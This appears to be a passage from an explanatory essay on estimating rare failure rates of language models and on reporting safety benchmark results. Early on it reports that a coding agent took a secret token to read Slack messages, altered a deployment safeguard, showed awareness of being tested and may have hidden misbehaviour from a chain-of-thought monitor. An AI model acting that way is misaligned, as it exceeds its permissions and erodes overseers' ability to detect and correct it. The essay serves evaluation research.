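Another model judged realism by comparing the real and simulated continuations of the same task and saying which was real. When the simulation had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference, but the model being tested might still notice something the judge missed.

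OpenAI has also used the method on several newer models. The GPT-5.5 card reports a slightly higher rate of misalignment than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed deployments only from the main branch of the code.

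The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance, and because both models had the same tasks, the comparison is much more convincing than one between two different periods of use. The absolute rates are less reliable, because OpenAI could use only tasks that involved at least one tool call and whose files it could reconstruct, and its employees don't use Codex the way customers do. OpenAI argues that tests of long-running models should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

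Test recognition is a bigger problem here than in chat. The judge was better at spotting the simulation, picking the replayed version as real in only 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the increase may be a trait of Astra's that would also appear in real use. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags.

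That check only removes cases where a model stated its suspicion. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information, according to the same system card. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. People could review a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models, judging only by what each model did, to find out how much of the improvement is real.

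## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a representative sample

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day, yet a representative sample of a million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing even one. A tester can find these failures much faster by writing prompts likely to cause them, and might get dangerous advice in response to 5% of those prompts. But that is 500,000 times the rate in use, so the tester's result doesn't show how common the failure is.

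The 9.5% comes from a short formula. If each use fails with probability r, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a tester samples n conversations and each has a small probability r of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends almost entirely on n · r, the expected number of failures. The chance is 63% when the expected number is one and 95% when it is three. To be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the tester needs a sample of about 30 million.

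### The rule of three

The same formula shows what a clean test rules out. After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For zero failures in 520 prompts, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%, close to the exact figure of 0.57% given earlier. A million conversations without a failure give a bound of three in a million, which is still thirty times the true rate in the example. If there is one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

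### How much a clean test proves

A regulator may also want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result. Either the system fails at some unacceptable rate p, or it fails at half that rate, which would be acceptable. A prompt passes with probability 1 − p under the first hypothesis and 1 − p/2 under the second, so n clean prompts multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by

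[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that the system is unacceptable by 0.073, cutting them by a factor of about 14. For a p of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77. Someone who started with a 50% belief that the system was unacceptable would then end up at 44%, so the test provides very little evidence.

Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed. These figures match Kaur's:

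| What the clean test should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a system that fails at rate p less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row suits a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The choice of half the rate as "acceptable" has a fairly small effect. Comparing p with a system that never fails would roughly halve the numbers in the three rows about odds.

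Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark, which can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that boundary, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. The exact boundary depends on how far the odds must fall and how many prompts are feasible. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and dividing them by 100 raises the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. But OpenAI graded some 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for its replay study, and with that many the boundary for halving the odds drops to 2 in a million. The firmer result is that a failure ten times as rare needs ten times as many prompts. Dividing the odds by 10 for a one-in-ten-million failure would take 46 million prompts.

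All these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent trials, and paraphrases aren't. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the system always treated all ten alike, the upper bound would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. The rate p also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. A judge that also flags borderline replies will find more failures, so a smaller test can measure a rare category, but the resulting rate then includes borderline replies.

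Finding a failure can count in a system's favour. In 520 prompts, a system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times. A single failure therefore fits the lower rate better, by a factor of about seven. The reverse is true for rarer failures. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, one failure raises the odds of the unacceptable rate by 54%, while a test with no failures lowers them by only 23%.

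Instead of ever larger benchmarks, Kaur proposes a test that better distinguishes dangerous systems from acceptable ones. Suppose an expert's attempt to make a system misbehave succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful attempt then divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine, as would about 4,400 prompts without a failure for a p of 1 in 1,000. If experts also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful attempt divides the odds by only 1.5. An attempt counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies before it.

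These success rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the 90%, a developer would have to try the procedure on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Expert attempts also don't show how often users would see a failure.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, because few answers to a given prompt contain it, or both. All three systems in this table fail once in ten million messages:

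| System | Share of messages that can cause the failure | h on those messages | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 100% | One answer is enough, given the right prompt |
| B | All of them | 1 in 10 million | Any prompt will do, given tens of millions of answers |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | A sensitive prompt fails after thousands of answers |

Asking system A the same question a million times is useless unless the tester already has the right question, while collecting a wide variety of prompts for system B is a waste of effort. Most benchmarks take one answer per prompt, so a prompt with a failure probability h of 1 in 10,000 almost always looks safe.

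In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing only one answer per request can miss. For each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, used without jailbreaks, they compared a single answer generated without randomness with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
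|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Only 17.9% of requests were flagged for the Olmo model, so the judge's false alarm rate on that model's answers must be about 2 in 100,000 or lower. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on the Llama and Qwen models, most of the increase for them is real.

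Broadwater's repeated sampling borrows from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat, high voltage or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater repeats each prompt at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is) and treats every answer as an independent trial. That is a reasonable approximation for one prompt at one temperature, although Broadwater warns that conditions on a shared server could make answers resemble one another. But raising the temperature changes the system, so a developer whose product runs at 0.3 can't use a failure rate measured at 0.8 without correcting it.

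### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues also estimate a small h without generating tens of thousands of answers, by applying importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

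Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 tries. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 tries.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could only check this for fairly common failures, because their reference was 10,000 answers from the original model. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in such a sample, and they excluded requests where no failure appeared. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, and the experiment does not confirm those. The method also requires access to the model's weights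 (the numbers inside it), so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, blend a model with a less safe version of itself in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often. The logarithm of this rate falls in a nearly straight line as the share of the original model grows, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. They report that this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and outperformed importance sampling.

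The 30-fold saving was measured on a sorting task. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and tested how well each method identified the ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. A method that made every rate a hundred times too high would sort the requests just as well, so the 30-fold figure doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are. Pernice and Aranguri's example plots do compare predicted and measured rates for individual prompts.

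For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a modified copy specially for each event. The training rewards the copy for producing the event more often but penalises it for drifting too far from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, both tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate the chance that a short continuation of "Once upon a time" contains a given word, several given words, or text that a simple classifier rates as profane. Here are some of the GPT-2 results, where the goal was to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts:

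| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed from the copy | Total computing cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times lower |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| 1 in 10 to 100 million (average of ten events) | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times lower |

The plain-sampling column follows the rule of three. An estimate of zero is useless on this measure, so the tester needs enough samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, which is about three divided by the event's probability. Training a copy is more efficient than plain sampling only for events rarer than roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000.

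Yang and colleagues chose such artificial events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely, down to one in a billion, from the model's own word-by-word probabilities. Their method is therefore the best-verified of these methods for very rare events. But nobody can calculate the true probability that an agent deletes a customer's database, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes realistic failures hard to evaluate.

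A copy can also learn only some of the ways an event can happen. If it produces one kind of harmful answer constantly and almost never produces another, the sample will probably miss the second kind and the estimate will be too low, which is more dangerous in safety work than an estimate that is too high. The effective sample size can still look adequate, because the sample contains none of the answers that would have had huge weights.

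### Searching for rare prompts

When the failure depends on the prompt, as in system A, the tester has to sample unusual prompts and still know how probable each one was. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made this possible by defining the prompt distribution themselves. They used eight recipes for random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or capital letters after "He screamed:". A "failure" occurred when a particular token (a word or part of one) was the model's top prediction for what comes next. The models had only one to four layers, small enough to run on 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton then tested how well each estimation method could estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using only 65,536 runs of the model.

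Importance sampling did best. Another approach split the numbers the model computes internally into two parts that seemed to vary independently, then recombined parts from different runs, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton compare this to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number. It is easy to estimate the probability of a chosen number even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

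Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also define their own random prompts, but their method works on commercial models because it needs only the replies. They looked for replies that run on for at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves endlessly, which waste a great deal of computing. Their procedure, called RareTrap, approaches the rare event in stages:

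1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth with the longest replies.
2. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the reply is still at least as long as the shortest one kept. The changes follow rules that preserve the relative probabilities of the prompts.
3. Keep the longest tenth again and repeat until enough replies reach 20,000 tokens.
4. Multiply the proportions from all the stages.

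For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated rate of replies that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one reply of that length.

RareTrap's estimates, averaged over five runs, agreed with plain sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the two. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. The method also requires a failure that comes in degrees, as when a reply gets halfway to 20,000 tokens. If an agent has never leaked a password, its behavior doesn't show which prompts bring it closer to leaking one.

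### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test

Most of the methods so far need at least some failures, from either the original model or an altered one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that no test prompt has yet produced. They call h the elicitation probability and look at how its highest values grow as the number of prompts increases:

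1. Measure h for every test prompt.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Plot −log(−log h) against the logarithm of n, where 1/n is the share of prompts with an h at least that high.
4. Draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

A straight line on this unusual scale has a simple meaning. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest h shrinks by the same factor. If it halves each time, the pattern looks like this:

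| Number of prompts | Highest h to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) |

A tester whose worst prompt out of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 answers would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail once in ten. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of random quantities follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line used in this forecast. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution applies and then check the forecasts.

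For the main experiment, a language model wrote large numbers of requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast for 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models from 2024 and their versions before safety training. They compared the straight line with a bell curve fitted to all the test prompts on the same scale. Converted from logarithms, the average errors were

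| Forecast | Straight line through the worst ten | Bell curve through all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest h among the new prompts | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts with h above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 test prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

In the paper's headline result, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest h in 86% of cases. In the main experiment, the figure was 72%. If the factor of 50 describes the same forecasts as that 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be close or far off. The straight-line errors do lean in the safer direction, since only 34% of those forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

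These errors concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but often extremely small. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error in the highest h was only a factor of 1.5, and the method correctly forecast whether any prompt would fail more than half the time in 75% of cases. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only 10,000 prompts and a small number of substances.

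The line can only extend a trend that the test prompts already show. If one user in a million discovers a new kind of jailbreak, the ten worst prompts in an ordinary test will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a large service receives billions of messages.

Measuring h by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues offer their weighted estimates as a less compute-intensive input for such forecasts. They rewrote 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, put 30% of the results in a test set and predicted the highest h in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy because the random split put different wordings of almost every request in both sets.

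### From a rare-event estimate to a failure rate in use

All of these methods need the deployment distribution P to give a failure rate in use. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Their random prompts come from the vocabulary of a small language model, and switching to another small model changed some of the probabilities by up to a factor of about 100. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, which suggests that they have little in common with ordinary messages.

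Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in that distribution to later work. Even if the assumption holds, turning a forecast for 100,000 dangerous requests into a forecast for a period of time requires knowing how common such requests are. A service with a billion messages a day would receive 100,000 of them in one day if they make up one message in 10,000, but would take almost three years if they make up one in ten million.

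An accurate h for a single prompt is even further from a rate, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of failure. When Angell and colleagues rewrote a question about spreading xenophobia in 25 ways, none meant as an attack, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst new version. If all the other wordings are practically safe, the failure rate for the question is 1.1% when one in 25 people who ask it use the worst wording, and 0.003% when one in 10,000 do. Angell and colleagues write that a model of what ordinary users send would be an extremely valuable next step.

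With P, the savings can be very large. Take system C, where one message in 1,000 is sensitive and those messages have an average h of 1 in 10,000. To see about 100 failures directly, a tester would need a billion messages. Alternatively, the tester could label 100,000 random messages from the log, find about 100 sensitive ones, and estimate h for each from 500 weighted answers. That takes 50,000 answers, and multiplying the two results gives

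1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

This works only if the labelling catches every kind of message that can cause the failure, and if h is similar across the sensitive messages. Suppose one sensitive message in 1,000 has an h of 10% and the rest never fail. The average h is still 1 in 10,000, but there is a 90% chance that none of the tester's 100 messages is one of the dangerous ones. The estimate would then be zero, however precisely the tester had measured h for each message. To guard against this, the tester can use a larger number of sensitive messages with fewer answers to each, or search deliberately for the dangerous wordings and then check in the log how often people use them.

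## Reporting a failure rate and checking a published one

A developer could use the same 10,000 verdicts on system X, the example from earlier sections, to report a failure rate of 5.2% on the test or about 0.10% in real use. Readers can't work out the real-use rate from the test rate alone, nor can they check the real-use rate if it is the only figure reported.

This table lists what a reader needs in order to check the second figure, with invented entries for system X.

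| Item | Entry for system X |
|---|---|
| Population | Messages from adult users in October, except those from banned or opted-out accounts |
| Unit | One reply to one message |
| How prompts entered the test | 2,000 random messages per category from October's log |
| Weights and their source | 90%, 6%, 3%, 0.9% and 0.1% of use, from a random sample of messages that people sorted by hand |
| Result in each category | 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% |
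| Exact counts | 0, 2, 20, 100 and 400 failures out of 2,000 each |
| Weighted rate and interval | 0.10%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.24%; messages from the same user were no more alike than others |
| Other plausible weights | 0.07% to 0.17% if categories D and E are half or twice as common as in the log |
| Check after release | Same judge, 100,000 random messages from the first month; more than 240 failures count as a miss |

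The exact counts matter most for category A, because readers can't work out how much it might add to the overall failure rate from percentages alone. By the rule of three, a category with no failures in 2,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.15%, so A alone could add up to 0.135 percentage points to the overall rate.

The interval is valid only if the weights are right, so the report should also give the range of failure rates under other weights. Developers should choose these alternative weights before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to leave out the ones that give high failure rates. Kaur wants developers to register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, and they should register the weights too.

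OpenAI's replay study is a good precedent for the last item, because OpenAI froze its forecasts before release and published the misses. A developer who does the same should publish the new usage shares next to the new failure rate. If category D's share has doubled, the forecast for system X should have been about 0.15%, and a result near that would mean that users changed and the system didn't. There is still little official advice on this step. NIST (2026) collected practitioners' views on monitoring AI systems after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

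### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a clean result. A developer fills it in once per harm category for each model. Several fields match the items above: the trial unit, the exact number of trials and failures, the number of replies per prompt, and how strongly related prompts resemble one another. The developer also reports two intervals, an exact one from the raw counts and another from a statistical model that allows for related prompts. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials.

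Other fields are for the likelihood ratio of the result and the two success rates used to calculate it, one against dangerous systems and one against acceptable ones. Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data this requires. That seems optimistic for the success rates, and Kaur admits that the rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate.

The template has no field for a category's share of use, the source of that share or a total across categories. The field closest to weighting, "distributional coverage", records the distance between the test prompts and each component of real traffic, such as ordinary use and deliberate attacks. That distance doesn't measure how much of the traffic each component makes up.

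For example, suppose a developer documents two harm categories perfectly, with failure rates of 5% and 0.1%. If 99% of the messages in these two categories belong to the first, the combined rate is about 4.95%. If 99% belong to the second, it is about 0.15%. All 44 completed fields would be compatible with either rate. The template still suits Kaur's purpose, which is to determine what a clean result proves about a single category. It would also work for a rate in use if it included each category's share of use, the source and date of that share, and the share multiplied by the failure rate. The sum of these products over all categories is the overall rate.

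### What the Claude 2 card lets a reader calculate

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, from July 2023, gives unusually exact counts: four flagged prompts out of 328, with five replies sampled for each. There are three different rates a reader might want from this:

| Rate | What the published counts allow |
|---|---|
| Share of test prompts with a bad reply | 4 / 328 = 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% |
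| Share of test replies that were bad | Somewhere between 5 and 18 of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1% |
| Share of users' messages that get a bad reply | No estimate |

The interval in the first row is Kaur's. It assumes the prompts are independent, so it is too narrow if many of them are similar.

The published counts give only a range for the second rate. On one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its five replies, which means two or three. If a single bad reply was enough to flag a prompt, each of the other three prompts had between one and five bad replies. The total number of bad replies is then at least 2 + 3 = 5 and at most 3 + 15 = 18.

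The third rate depends on how common such prompts are. If one message in 100 resembles the test prompts and all other messages are safe, between 0.003% and 0.011% of messages get a bad reply. If only one message in 10,000 resembles them, both figures are a hundred times smaller. Not knowing how common these prompts are can easily make the estimate uncertain by a factor of a hundred, compared with a factor of less than four from the missing reply counts.

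Kaur writes that Anthropic could have resolved the ambiguity with no added burden by stating the unit of analysis and either the correlation or the effective sample size. That would improve the interval, but to supply the missing numerator, Anthropic would also have had to publish the count of bad replies for each of the four flagged prompts. The third rate would still have required usage data.

Most developers published less than this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card of May 2025. Only one result included both the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful replies, and none included the information needed to account for related prompts. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers no models from 2026.

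Leaving out the counts can hide how uncertain a failure rate is. A rate of 1.2% might mean 4 failures in 328 prompts or 1 in 83. With 1 in 83, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 6.5%.

### The same questions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports two kinds of failure rate, and the answers to these questions are very different for each. One kind comes from Challenging Prompts. Because OpenAI picked these prompts for their difficulty, no weighting would turn the score into a failure rate in real use, and the card rightly warns readers about this.

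The other kind comes from replaying real coding tasks, and it does well on most of the items:

| Item | Replayed coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Population | Tasks that OpenAI's own employees gave to its coding agent |
| Unit | One task |
| How tasks entered the test | Only tasks with at least one tool call and files that OpenAI could reconstruct |
| Weights | Each task counts once, as in the log |
| Exact counts | 34 tasks with serious flags out of 54,218, or 0.063% |

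From the counts, a reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.043% to 0.088%. The interval would be wider if tasks from the same employee tended to fail together. With a design effect of 3, for example, it would be about 70% wider.

This rate measures use by OpenAI's employees, and customers may use the agent differently. Suppose the agent gets serious flags on 0.2% of long tasks and 0.03% of short ones, and a fifth of the employees' tasks are long. The overall rate is then 0.064%, close to the published figure. A customer whose tasks are half long and half short would see a rate of 0.115%, nearly twice as high and well outside the interval. Customers could do this calculation themselves if developers published the counts by length and type of task.

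The card's comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is based on plenty of data, but many claims of improvement are not. Kaur calculates that if each model gets its own set of prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%, and with the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined, it is 59%. Giving both models the same prompts usually improves these odds. Even so, a finding of "no significant difference" on a few hundred prompts doesn't show that the new model is as safe as the old one.

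### When a model knows the test

A failure rate can also be wrong because the test prompts are famous. People usually worry that a model has learned to pass a public test it saw during training, which would make the failure rate too low. An experiment with a well-known insider-trading scenario suggests that the rate can also be too high.

In the scenario, a model acts as a stock trader under pressure and can make an illegal trade on inside information. Researchers wrote 200 new versions with the same meaning, in four groups of 50 that ranged from much shorter to much longer than the original. They ran each version 100 times on every model and recorded how often the model went along with the trade. The models behaved in very different ways:

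- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade in any version.
- Llama 2 failed more often as the prompts approached the original's length and kept failing on much longer ones, but the original wording didn't stand out.
- Claude Haiku 3 failed most on the original and on versions of similar length, and less on much shorter or longer ones.
- Llama 3.3 failed more than 85% of the time on the original wording, compared with 1% on shorter versions.
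- Qwen 3 went from 0% on the much shorter versions to about 30% on the slightly shorter ones.

The researchers suspect that the scenario entered the newer models' training data and left a blind spot around the familiar wording, but they say the cause is an open question. Prompt length may also matter, because a longer prompt has more room for details that put the model under pressure. Llama 2 did worse on longer prompts too, and it can't have learned the scenario because it is older. A good test of the memorisation theory would compare the original scenario with new ones of the same length and the same amount of pressure.

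Whatever the cause, the result shows that a published rate can depend heavily on the wording tested. Hardly any user will ever send the original wording, so it has practically no weight in real use, but it has all the weight in a test that uses only that scenario. A tester who used only the original would conclude that Llama 3.3 nearly always breaks the law here, and one who used only the short versions would conclude that it hardly ever does, but neither rate measures how the model would treat actual traders.

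A reader can therefore ask whether the prompts were public before the model's training ended, and how well the model does on new rewordings. Kaur's template has two fields for the second question, one for consistency across rewordings and one for attacks that the developer held back. But the rewordings should resemble what users write, because an average over 200 invented versions still relies on made-up weights.

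### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on it from late January to the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft's principles for test design include "external validity", meaning that results should hold in real-world use.

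Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews NIST's draft practice by practice. Like NIST's companion report AI 800-3, the draft separates chance variation in a model's answers from chance variation in which questions are chosen. This breakdown omits the error from weighting the prompts incorrectly.

The draft's most useful suggestion for weighting is that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as the average. Readers could then reweight the items for their own users without the developer having to reveal usage data.

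The draft also describes publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers strongly endorse it. They searched transcripts from a customer service benchmark for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, which the benchmark's accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. Transcripts also let readers apply their own definition of failure, which changes h but not the weights. The researchers also want developers to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and not to treat a single run as proof of reliability.

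As of the end of November 2026, NIST doesn't seem to have finished AI 800-2. NIST's AI centre doesn't include a final version in its news list, although it doesn't include the January draft either. In July, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the draft.

That guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group of government bodies whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends that outside evaluators match the conditions of real use as far as is practical, and gives the prompt format, the style of interaction and the complexity of tasks as examples. It does not list how often each kind of request occurs, so a test could match all three examples and still count a one-in-a-million request as heavily as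 the most common one. The guide also excludes interpreting results, testing refusals and measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which together cover most of what a safety failure rate is about.

In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) say what a published model description should contain. Their default template recommends evaluation results but doesn't require them. Confidence intervals and reports on the model's performance after release come under an optional field. A developer could therefore follow the template and publish a bare percentage or no percentage at all. This may be sensible for a voluntary standard that has to suit every kind of AI model, but it means that following the template doesn't show that a published failure rate applies to real use.

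### What a reader may conclude

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of a probability, so that nobody mistakes it for a forecast. They also want every benchmark to state which risks it leaves out and what it assumes about deployment, and found that only 72 of the 210 they reviewed were explicit about such limits. Better labels would help, but a reader still has to decide what to do with the number. That depends mostly on what the report discloses about weights and selection:

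| The published rate comes from | A reader may conclude | A reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of real use, or categories with known weights and typical prompts | How often the system fails for the stated population and period, within the interval and the range for other weights | How often it fails for other users or later periods, or how it holds up against a determined attacker |
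| Categories with unknown weights | How often it fails on the test prompts in each category. If the categories cover all use and the prompts are typical, the rate in use lies between the lowest and highest category rates | The rate in use, or which of two models fails less in use, unless one is better in every category |
| Prompts selected for difficulty | That the system can fail in the ways the test found, and how it compares with other models on those prompts | The rate in use, whether that rate has risen or fallen since the last model, or that a score of zero means no failures |
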